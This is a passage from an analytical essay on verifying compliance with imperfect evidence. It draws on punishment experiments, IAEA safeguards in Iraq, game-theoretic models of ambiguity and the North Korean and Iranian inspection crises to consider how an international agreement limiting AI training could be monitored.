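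Strong punishment used up less, about 4.5 a round, even though each point did twice the damage, because players contributed much more often and so gave one another fewer reasons to punish.

The evidence that regular punishment is worse than none is weaker than these averages suggest. Ambrus and Greiner compared 20 groups that had regular punishment with 19 that had none. A rank test of whether groups of one kind tend to earn more than groups of the other found no significant difference (p = 0.319, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). A regression on the same data did find a significant loss. The rank test did show that regular punishment did worse than strong punishment with a faulty record (p = 0.033), and that errors in the record reduced earnings when players had regular punishment (p = 0.024).

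The loss does not seem to come from players still learning the game. Net earnings with regular punishment were roughly stable over the second half of the 50 rounds, and players kept punishing throughout.

Under regular punishment, players contributed 48% of the time, so only about 8% of the records that showed no contribution were false. About four-fifths of all punishment points went to players who really had kept their tokens, as calculated from the published averages. Most of the harm came from punishing these players without getting them to contribute more.

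The players' reactions help to explain why. Players punished after keeping their tokens became more likely to contribute in the next round, while those punished after contributing became less likely to. Noise makes punishment of contributors more common. It also lets players justify keeping their tokens, since they might be punished even if they contributed. With regular punishment and a faulty record, no group both began and ended the game with everyone contributing.

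With strong punishment, about 29% of the bad records were false, because real violations had become rarer. As in O'Neill's model, better deterrence made each alarm less likely to indicate a real violation.

In this experiment, welfare dips as punishment becomes more severe. Monitoring intensity stayed constant because the record covered every player in every round. The result therefore suggests that moderate penalties combined with imperfect evidence can reduce welfare, but it does not show what happens when inspectors visit more often.

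### Making the evidence worse

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) varied the accuracy of the evidence. Their 192 subjects, mostly students in Bonn, played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player could contribute any amount up to 20 and then received a report of each other player's contribution. The report was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise showed a random number. Players with the power to punish could pay one unit to take three from someone else.

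The table gives the average contribution and the share of the possible gains from cooperation that players achieved. A share of 0% means they earned what they would have if nobody had contributed or punished, and 100% means they earned what they would have if everyone had contributed everything. The last row comes from an earlier experiment with the same game in the same laboratory.

| Reports correct | Punishment | Average contribution | Share of gains, rounds 1–5 | Share of gains, rounds 6–10 |
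|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |

When reports were right only half the time, players who could punish earned much less than players who could not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Their average contribution was somewhat higher, though not significantly. As in the Australian experiment, the option to punish reduced welfare.

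When 10% of the reports were wrong, contributions hardly fell. But players with accurate reports did better as the game went on, because after some early punishment they cooperated and rarely needed to punish again. Players with slightly unreliable reports never reached that stage, and by the second half they were not doing significantly better than players without punishment.

Inaccurate reports did harm only when people could punish, and without punishment the accuracy of the reports made almost no difference. This suggests that an AI agreement could start sharing rough monitoring data early at little risk to cooperation, as long as the data trigger no penalties. But the experiment gives no reason to expect much benefit from sharing such data.

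Players punished more often when their evidence was worse, though each punishment was slightly milder. They punished in 13% of the possible cases when reports were always correct, in 18% when 90% were correct, and in 25% when half were. Grechenig and colleagues had expected worse evidence to reduce punishment, on the principle that it is better to let the guilty escape than to punish the innocent. Players with the power to punish could always have done as well as those without it, because anyone could have refrained from punishing at no cost.

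Even at 50%, the reports carried some information. If a player treats any report below 10 as an alarm, the design implies that someone who really gave less than 10 triggers it 72.5% of the time and someone who gave more triggers it 25% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. With the payoffs of the AI pause, the theory of repeated agreements would allow a good deal of cooperation at that ratio, provided that the parties saw the same signals and followed a common rule. But these players received separate reports and had no chance to agree on a rule.

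People punished for contributing too little gave about 0.7 units more in the next round for each point of punishment. People punished despite contributing at least the group's average gave about 0.5 units less. These reactions did not differ significantly with the accuracy of the reports, even though players knew when mistakes were common.

The Australian subjects were more forgiving. Contributors with a false record reduced their contributions less after punishment than contributors with a correct one. This may be because the Australian subjects could see the false record everyone else saw. In Bonn, players never learned what report had led to a punishment, so they could not tell an honest mistake from malice. If so, an inspectorate should show an accused government the evidence against it, even when that evidence is poor.

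Grechenig and colleagues argue that when guilt is uncertain, courts should require a high standard of proof, then impose the full penalty if the evidence meets it and none if it doesn't. They consider a mild penalty a bad compromise. They think international law already partly reflects this, since it restricts the sanctions that states may impose on one another, and many treaties require members to supply information.

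### Paying for better evidence

Unlike the players in Bonn, those in *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017) could pay for more accurate evidence. The experiment used a similar game with 240 subjects in Hamburg, again in groups of four but for 20 rounds. Reports were correct 50% of the time by default. One payment raised the accuracy to 75%, and two raised it to 100%. Each payment cost 0.2 units in some groups and 1 unit in others, out of the 22 units a player received each round.

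Most subjects were willing to pay a modest price for better information, and they nearly always bought complete accuracy rather than the halfway option, which cost half as much. Those who bought nothing usually did not punish. The group was substantially better off when its members could pay for better information.

Subjects punished often when they had poor evidence and no way to improve it, but those who could improve it either did so or mostly refrained from punishing. This suggests that people punish less recklessly when they can check the evidence. For an AI agreement, that is an argument for giving governments an easy way to check an alarm, such as a right to request an inspection, before they decide whether to retaliate.

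It also suggests that individuals rarely choose partial monitoring when thorough monitoring is affordable. Treaty negotiators may still agree to partial monitoring, through the kind of compromise that leaves both governments worse off in Gan's model.

In some of the Hamburg groups, players could see who had paid for information before they decided how much to contribute. Free-riding in these groups was lower when there was more monitoring, which fits the idea that visible monitoring serves as a warning. But players did not reliably buy more information when others could see them do it. When information was expensive, some may have decided that monitoring and then punishing would cost too much, and left both to others. An agreement among many companies could have the same problem if each had to pay to monitor the rest.

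### From students to governments

Players in these experiments earned small sums, on average about 29 Australian dollars in Sydney and 14 euros in Bonn. A government deciding whether to abandon an AI agreement has far more at stake, and it has lawyers, technical advisers and more than a minute to think. It also knows who its rival is, whereas the computers in Sydney and Bonn shuffled the players' labels between rounds so that nobody could build a reputation. The players could not discuss a suspicious record, but governments can ask about one and can offer compensation after a false accusation. Experimenters have repeatedly found that people cooperate more in games like these when they can talk. These differences suggest that governments would waste less on mistaken punishment than the students did.

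There are also reasons to expect governments to do worse than the students did. In more than a decade of research on the prisoners' dilemma, the psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler found that groups compete harder against other groups than individuals do against individuals. Members of a group, such as a cabinet or a company board, expect the other side to be hostile, encourage one another's selfishness and feel less personally responsible for the choice. Officials who feared that a rival was secretly training a dangerous system would also be under much more pressure to act than the students, who punished on bad evidence when they had lost only a few tokens.

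Professional experience can also change how people respond to an incentive. In 1990, the psychologists Arjaan Wit and Henk Wilke asked 239 managers and 124 undergraduates to choose between storing chemical waste, which was cheaper for their company, and treating it, which was better for the community. Students responded equally well to rewards from the parent company and from the government. Managers responded well to the company's rewards, but the government's rewards made them less likely to treat the waste. Regulators who rely on student experiments could misjudge how AI executives would react to a government's incentives.

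The shift from an ethical to a business decision seems more relevant to companies than to rival states. The plants in Tenbrunsel and Messick's scenario had promised restraint to avoid legislation, and each could profit by quietly breaking the promise. An AI company that has publicly committed to limit its training runs may be in a similar position. Some of its staff probably regard the commitment as a moral one, and a token fine could lead them to see it as a cost.

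Rival governments are less likely to start with a sense of moral duty towards each other, so they have less of it to lose. The experiments on mistaken evidence are probably more relevant to them, because the losses in those experiments do not depend on a shift from ethical to business thinking. They require only that people punish on weak evidence and that those wrongly punished become less willing to cooperate.

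## Iraq: inspecting only declared sites, and the doubt that followed

In the 1980s, inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraq secretly built a weapons programme. After 1991, inspectors had far wider access and Iraq gave up its weapons, but the United States did not believe it had done so and invaded in 2003.

### Safeguards before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, through a system called safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. But each state lists its own material and sites, and before 1991 inspectors spent nearly all their effort confirming that list.

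The inspectors' main method, material accountancy, resembles a warehouse audit. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant records what arrives, what leaves and what should remain. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, then count and measure the material themselves. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. In *Overview of IAEA Guidelines for State Systems of Accounting*, a lecture for officials who kept such accounts, Buechler (1983) said that safeguards aim to detect and deter diversion.

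Measurements are never exact, so the IAEA must decide how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors must notice it. The table uses figures from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a sudden diversion.

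| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

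Inspectors plan their sampling to have a set probability of detecting that a given amount of material is missing. The IAEA uses 90% where it wants a high probability and 20% where it accepts a low one, and it usually keeps the false alarm rate at 5% or less. At a 5% false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio is 18 for the high setting and 4 for the low one. The high setting is better than any of the tests in O'Neill's examples.

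The timeliness goals are less impressive. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but the goal allows inspectors a month, so they could meet it and still arrive after the parts were finished.

These figures apply only to material the state has declared, so a 90% chance of noticing missing uranium does not help inspectors find uranium the state never declared.

### What inspectors missed

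Iraq's Tuwaitha site had a Soviet research reactor and a French complex, Osirak, with two more reactors. The reactors were under safeguards, and throughout the 1980s inspectors reported no diversion of the declared material.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) reports that Iraq secretly tried four ways of enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. The most successful method used large electromagnets and first worked in January 1986. By 1987, a unit called Group 4 was working on the bomb itself. It was based at Tuwaitha, the same complex as the safeguarded reactors, so part of the secret programme went on close to where inspectors were doing their accounts.

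After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ordered a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb within six months. *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (Chayes, 2006) reports that Iraq had also started to divert nuclear material at Tuwaitha. The war that began in January 1991 ended the effort.

The scale of the programme surprised the United States, and Israeli intelligence had not heard of the secret enrichment work until 1989. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

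How close Iraq came to a bomb is less certain. Iraq later said, and the IAEA confirmed, that its magnets had produced about 1.2 kilograms of enriched uranium, far less than a bomb requires. But enrichment was about to expand, and Pauly cites two historians of the programme, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, who think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

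### Whether safeguards made things worse

Some critics argue that the safeguards drove Iraq's nuclear work to undeclared sites. The main rival explanation is the Israeli air strike that destroyed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route.

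The timing supports this. Saddam had told his scientists to explore a weapons option in 1979, but they drew up concrete plans only after the strike, and Iraq reorganised its atomic energy commission around those plans in January 1982. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. Saddam also said Iraq would bury its future installations, and he told the scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Iraq took these precautions against spies and bombers, which worried it much more than inspectors who went only where it sent them.

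But safeguards had probably affected Iraq's plans before the strike. According to Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it ever acquired a larger reactor free of safeguards, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons there. If inspectors had caught Iraq misusing Osirak, its supplier would probably have cut off the fuel.

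So the strike seems to explain the urgency and the secrecy, while safeguards help explain why Iraq would not have made its bomb material in a declared reactor. Safeguards were a modest success compared with no inspection. Without inspectors, Iraq could have used any reactors it managed to import. It turned instead to enrichment, which took most of a decade.

Safeguards made it easier for France and Italy to sell Iraq nuclear equipment, and Iraqi scientists learned from it. If the sellers would have refused without inspections, safeguards helped Iraq learn nuclear engineering legally. Nobody can say how much this mattered, but a compute agreement could have a similar effect if it made governments more willing to export chips to any country that accepted inspectors.

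The other criticism is that imperfect inspections could create a false sense of security. The Washington Institute warned of this in the debate before the 2003 war, citing the IAEA's failure to find a multibillion-dollar programme.

Inspecting only declared sites can miss most weapons programmes, and a government that forgets this will read too much into a clean report. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that another state has a weapons programme, and that nine out of ten such programmes would use only undeclared sites. Inspectors who catch 90% of violations at declared sites would then catch only 9% of all programmes. With a 5% false alarm rate, a clean report should lower the government's estimate from 10% to 9.6%. But a government that forgot about undeclared sites, and assumed inspectors would catch 90% of all programmes, would lower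 its estimate to 1.2%.

The harm therefore depends on whether anyone made that mistake about Iraq, and there is little evidence that anyone did. Israel plainly did not, since it bombed a reactor that was under safeguards. The American and Israeli intelligence services had their own sources and missed the programme too. Some of the false confidence may have come from the strike. Braut-Hegghammer warns in a brief that destroying a visible site can make outsiders think they have solved the problem.

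Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, take a similar view of weak safeguards in general. They tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and found that many seals were easy to defeat. They think a measure that only looks secure can still be useful, because it may discourage some cheats for a while and it gets inspectors into buildings where they can look around and talk to staff. It does damage when governments mistake it for real security or prefer it because it is cheaper and less painful.

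Inspecting declared sites mostly failed to help in Iraq in the 1980s. The inspections protected the material they covered but missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. There is little sign that they led Iraq to cheat more.

### What the reforms added

Between 1992 and 1997, the IAEA's governing board approved a series of changes. Some needed no new legal powers. For example, inspectors could start taking swabs and other samples at places they already had the right to enter, to look for the tiny traces that nuclear work leaves. Other changes needed a further agreement with each state, called an Additional Protocol, which requires the state to report more of its nuclear-related activities and let inspectors into more places. The board approved the model text for these agreements on 15 May 1997, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

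Inspectors used to work out how a state might take material from a particular plant. They now also map every plausible route to a bomb, including routes that use a secret plant, and look for evidence of each step. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes this focus on the state as a whole as the latest stage in the safeguards system's development.

Wider coverage can lead to less intensive checks. Once the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may inspect the declared sites less. The short conversion times in the table assume that a secret plant is ready to process whatever the state diverts, and without such a plant, diverted material takes longer to become dangerous. Inspecting less is therefore sensible if the conclusion is right, but if it is wrong, the IAEA will have reduced its checks on declared material in a state that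 has a secret place to process it.

Additional Protocols are also voluntary. Around 2020, the IAEA counted 136 states that had one in force, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Chayes considers them an important start but notes that they do not fully solve the problem of finding undeclared activities, and that states still resist unannounced inspections.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the IAEA's 2024 findings about these states covered only "selected facilities". A US–Chinese compute agreement modelled on safeguards would be based on a system that neither country has fully accepted for its own nuclear material. Finding undeclared sites, the hardest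 part of safeguards, would be just as necessary for data centres.

### Disarmed but not believed

In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would verify this with the IAEA. Sanctions would stay until Iraq had cooperated. They hurt Iraq because it had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

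Saddam decided to comply with the demand to disarm while hiding how much Iraq had to disarm. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining weapons and many of the records. Kamil told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Iraqi leaders expected inspectors to find nothing that contradicted the declaration and to leave quickly.

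Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret rather than in front of inspectors, it had no proof that it had disarmed. It could offer only its word, which became less credible with each lie that inspectors uncovered. When Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq admitted much more about its past programmes because it feared he had already revealed it. The new admissions were largely true, but they also confirmed that Iraq had been lying for four years.

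According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), further admissions by Iraq made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. By 1998, the United States had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone and that sanctions would last as long as he did. That left him nothing to gain from cooperating, and Iraq stopped. The inspectors left in December 1998. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq did not let inspectors back in until late 2002.

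The inspectors found no stockpiles, but this did not reassure the United States. Charles Duelfer, a former UNSCOM official, recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that American analysts had come to assume the regime always lied because it had weapons to hide. If analysts believe a cheat would hide everything, they learn almost nothing from an empty warehouse. The United States invaded on 20 March 2003.

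After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under Duelfer, searched the country and found that Saddam had chosen not to keep militarily significant stocks of banned weapons between the two wars, according to a PBS summary (2004). Chayes points out that UNMOVIC had been closer to the truth than American intelligence.

The inspections of the 1990s had therefore achieved most of what their designers wanted. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* attributes the destruction of the stockpiles to Saddam's fear that inspectors would find them, and Chayes thinks the inspectors' presence may have contributed to his decision. Compliance was high by the end, but neither side benefited much from it. Iraq was under sanctions for more than a decade and was then invaded, and the United States fought a war to remove weapons that did not exist.

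How much of this can be blamed on poor verification depends on why the United States went to war, which scholars still dispute. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and the other that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Debs and Monteiro fit the first school because they argue that the main motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If they are right, better verification might have prevented the war, but if the second school is right, it might only have changed the justification.

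### Why Iraq left the doubt in place

The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam deliberately maintained some of the doubt. According to the British Iraq Inquiry's summary of the group's report, he wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. In testimony reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Duelfer said Saddam explained after his capture that he "purposely gave an ambiguous impression" about his weapons to deter Iran. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved him in the war with Iran in the 1980s, and that his arsenal had deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

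If Saddam was bluffing, he also misled his own side. Many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons, RFE/RL reported. Duelfer adds in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam's subordinates were too frightened to report honestly, so Saddam could not be sure of the facts either.

Later work on Iraqi records makes the bluff look less important. Pauly finds no new evidence of a bluff in the records, but many discussions of a simpler worry, that each new admission would anger the United States and embarrass the countries defending Iraq at the UN. In August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread." In a lecture about the final months, Braut-Hegghammer adds that the regime had great difficulty getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors, even as the threat of war grew.

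Saddam also feared for his personal safety. By the late 1990s, UNSCOM inspectors looking for hidden weapons wanted to search the organisations that guarded him. He suspected the inspectors of helping people who wanted to kill or overthrow him, and American officials admitted in 1999 that they had collected intelligence through UNSCOM.

These motives can coexist, but they call for different remedies. A state that hides its past out of fear of punishment needs a credible promise that honesty will bring relief. A state that worries about spying needs limits on what inspectors can see and pass on. But if a state is bluffing to deter a neighbour, more accurate inspection takes away that deterrent, and the state may want a real weapon instead.

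### When refusing inspection reduces proliferation

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this last case. A small power decides whether to start a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to let inspectors in. The inspectors never make mistakes, and their visits cost almost nothing. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack.

The big power may be one of three types, and only it knows which. A dove does not want to attack even an unarmed country. A hawk attacks even if it knows the small power is armed. An opportunist attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed and holds back if it knows the small power is armed. The small power's leader may be ordinary or, with a small probability, "crazy", the model's term for a leader likely to do something very dangerous with the weapons, such as share them with terrorists.

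Inspections that reveal everything are dangerous for an unarmed small power, because an opportunist can learn from them that it is safe to attack. The small power therefore has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, an opportunist has to consider that the small power might be armed. This doubt protects the small power even when it has no weapons, which gives it less reason to arm.

These invented numbers meet the model's conditions and illustrate the effect. The big power's payoff from attacking is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and is 10 lower if the small power is armed. If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, the weapons lower its payoff by 4 under an ordinary leader and by 12 under a crazy one, and the chance of a crazy leader is 5%. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 2 if it is attacked while armed. It also loses 2.5 if it runs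 a weapons programme, which succeeds 80% of the time.

| | Inspections reveal everything | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary leader starts a programme | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that the small power ends up armed | 80% | 42% |
| Chance of an attack | 28% | 39% |
| Payoff to a big power that never attacks | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| Payoff to a small power with an ordinary leader | −3.9 | −3.9 |

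With inspections, the big power attacks an unarmed small power half the time and an armed one 22% of the time, so weapons are well worth having. Without inspections, it attacks 39% of the time whether or not the small power is armed. A weapons programme then reduces the small power's expected losses by 8 × 80% × 39%, or 2.5, which equals the programme's cost. An ordinary leader therefore has no preference about arming, and arms about half the time.

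An armed small power also refuses inspections in this outcome. If it revealed its weapons, the big power would conclude that it was the crazy type and attack 60% of the time.

Every type of big power does better here without inspections, including opportunists, who can no longer check whether a country is armed before attacking it. They sometimes attack an armed country by mistake, but they face armed countries much less often. Proliferation falls, but attacks become more frequent.

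The result holds only for programmes of moderate cost, from about 2.1 to 3.0 in this example. A cheaper programme is so attractive that secrecy does not deter it enough, and at least some opportunists would prefer inspections. Above 3.0, an ordinary leader would not arm even in full view of inspectors, and the usual case for inspection is correct.

Baliga and Sjöström also find a middle course that works under some conditions. The big power can send either a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. Opportunists send the tough message because they can use the information. Doves and hawks have already decided whether to attack, so they send the conciliatory message to discourage the small power from arming. This fails if hawks are too common relative to doves, because the small power then has no reason to trust the conciliatory message.

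Iraq fits the model only in part. Saddam had no weapons for years while others believed he did, and the war was the kind of mistake that ambiguity can cause. But the model doesn't include sanctions, and Iraq disarmed under pressure from inspectors, not because doubt made weapons unnecessary. If Pauly is right that Iraq mainly feared punishment for its past, the model explains even less.

The model also compares only perfect inspections with none, so it does not cover partial monitoring. Inspections do harm in the model because the big power cannot credibly promise to leave the small power alone after learning that it is defenceless. If the big power could, the small power would have much less reason to arm or to keep inspectors out.

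## North Korea and Iran: inspections that raised questions they could not settle

In the 1980s, inspectors in Iraq found the declared material in order and had no reason to look further. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors could tell that something was wrong, but neither government gave them the access they needed to find out what. Other governments then had to act on a suspicion that nobody could confirm or rule out.

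### Plutonium that did not match the records

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Its first declaration covered a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon, the Radiochemical Laboratory, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on fuel from a small reactor at the same site. It showed inspectors the liquid waste and the product, about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of the 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

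The composition of plutonium reflects how and when it was produced. Plutonium contains several isotopes, or forms of different mass, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays steadily into americium. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives a rough date for the extraction. Traces of plutonium left in the waste should have the same isotope proportions as the plutonium extracted in the same run.

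Inspectors could therefore compare the product, the waste and North Korea's account of the fuel. By July 1992, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they had found that the product did not match the account of the fuel, and that the product and waste did not appear to come from a single run. The obvious explanation was that North Korea had run the plant more than once and kept some of the plutonium, but the samples could not show how much. In January 1993, IAEA officials told North Korea that the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms".

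North Korea blamed an IAEA calculation error. It also said that in 1975 its scientists had poured the solution from an early plutonium experiment into the waste tank, an explanation it repeated in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995). Old waste in the tank could explain why the waste did not match the product, but not why the product did not match the fuel.

Analysing more waste might have settled the matter by showing how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The IAEA had reason to believe that two other sites at Yongbyon stored nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested that the building had another level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit because the site was military and the IAEA had used information from a third party.

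To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before seeing such evidence, a foreign government thinks there is a 70% chance that North Korea has declared everything, a 20% chance that it is hiding a few grams and a 10% chance that it is hiding enough for a bomb. Samples would fail to match 5% of the time if the declaration were complete and 90% of the time if North Korea were hiding any amount. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that it is hiding something, with a likelihood ratio of 18. But a mismatch is equally likely whether the hidden amount is small or large, so it doesn't help the government tell whether North Korea is hiding a few grams or enough for a bomb.

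The mismatch raises the chance that North Korea is hiding a bomb's worth of plutonium from 10% to about 30%. North Korea then refuses a visit. If a state would refuse 30% of the time when hiding only military secrets, 60% when hiding grams of plutonium, and 90% when hiding a bomb's worth, the refusal raises the chance to about 41%. Good waste samples would have moved it close to 0% or 100%.

### Refusal, withdrawal and the approach to war

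On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The safeguards agreement allowed special inspections when a state's own information was inadequate, but inspectors needed North Korea's agreement to enter additional places. If it refused, the IAEA's governing board could declare access urgent and then report the refusal to the UN Security Council, but nobody could force North Korea to let the inspectors in.

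The failure in Iraq made the agency less willing to drop the matter. Time's *Bomb Brigades* described its hard line as an attempt to avoid a similar embarrassment. The board backed Blix on 25 February and asked for another report within a month. North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, a joint US-South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

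The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. The Security Council took up the matter on 11 May by 13 votes to none, according to the United Nations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, reported at the time that North Korea considered itself outside the treaty and had suspended its withdrawal only to allow talks with the United States.

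For the next year, North Korea allowed some monitoring but treated it as a concession. In March 1994 it blocked part of an inspection at the Radiochemical Laboratory. It later permitted some of the blocked steps as "a special exception", a decision the IAEA linked to progress in North Korea's talks with the United States. North Korea was now using access to bargain, and a government that can do that has a reason to keep the inspectors' questions open.

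In May 1994, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods and measure them to determine whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel or North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier one. North Korea unloaded the rods without keeping track of their positions, and in early June the IAEA reported that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from them.

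The United States began to seek sanctions, which North Korea said it would regard as an act of war. The Pentagon had studied a strike on Yongbyon. On 16 June, President Clinton and his advisers were discussing whether to send more troops to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had offered to freeze the programme.

### Freezing the present and postponing the past

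Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the small reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory and construction of two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze, and the unloaded fuel went into sealed canisters. In return, an American-led group was to build two power reactors less suited to making weapons and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

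North Korea could wait to resolve the plutonium discrepancy until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it had to satisfy the IAEA about its original declaration before the key nuclear components arrived. The negotiators had decided that preventing further plutonium production was more urgent than establishing how much North Korea had already produced. Any hidden plutonium was perhaps enough for one or two bombs. The fuel in the canisters held enough for about five, and the larger reactors would have produced far more.

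The project never reached that stage. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

### Whether inspections made the Korean crisis worse

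The inspections set off the crisis. Without the samples, there would have been no mismatch to explain, no special inspection to refuse and perhaps no notice of withdrawal. North Korea came close to war over what may have been a small amount of plutonium, and refusing the special inspection made the amount look larger.

But without inspections, the reactor would have kept running. The United States had watched Yongbyon by satellite since the 1980s, so it would still have been suspicious, but with worse evidence. North Korea would eventually have unloaded the fuel, with no inspectors there to see it or seal the canisters. The inspections increased the risk of war for about a year and helped to produce a freeze that lasted eight years. Whether they were worth the risk depends on how likely war was in June 1994, which nobody can measure.

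If North Korea had hidden only grams of plutonium, full access would have been better for everyone. If it had hidden kilograms, full access would have exposed this, so it would have refused, as it did. Inspectors could not have obtained full access by asking more firmly, so the realistic alternative to partial inspections was no inspections.

The dispute was also about more than plutonium. North Korea had lost Soviet support and wanted direct talks with the United States. In September 1993, its atomic energy minister told Blix that the nuclear question was a political issue, and that the IAEA "must not unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only", according to correspondence circulated by the United Nations. If he meant it, North Korea might have started a crisis over another issue even without the dispute over inspections.

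### Monitoring under the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers gave inspectors better ways to follow up a suspicion. Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep its stockpile too small for a bomb. These limits were meant to increase the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In the terms used for an AI pause, they lengthened the response window.

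Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants every day, and instruments there measured enrichment levels continuously. Monitoring also covered uranium ore concentrate and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would have had to hide a source of uranium, centrifuges and a place to run them. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors access to undeclared places.

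If Iran objected to a visit, the deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve the dispute. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree, a commission of the deal's members had another 7 to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 to comply. Critics thought this was long enough to remove evidence from a building. The delay is less of a problem for uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove, than it would be for an AI training run, whose operator could delete the files in an afternoon.

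The IAEA (2025) put the cost of implementing the protocol and monitoring the deal in Iran at only €10.4 million a year, so cost does not explain why the system was hard to sustain.

| Period | What inspectors could monitor | Highest enrichment level | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2018 | Declared sites, uranium supply and centrifuge workshops, with access to undeclared places | 3.67% | Whether Iran had any undeclared activity, which the IAEA was still evaluating |
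| May 2018 to February 2021 | The same | 20% | Where uranium traces at undeclared sites had come from |
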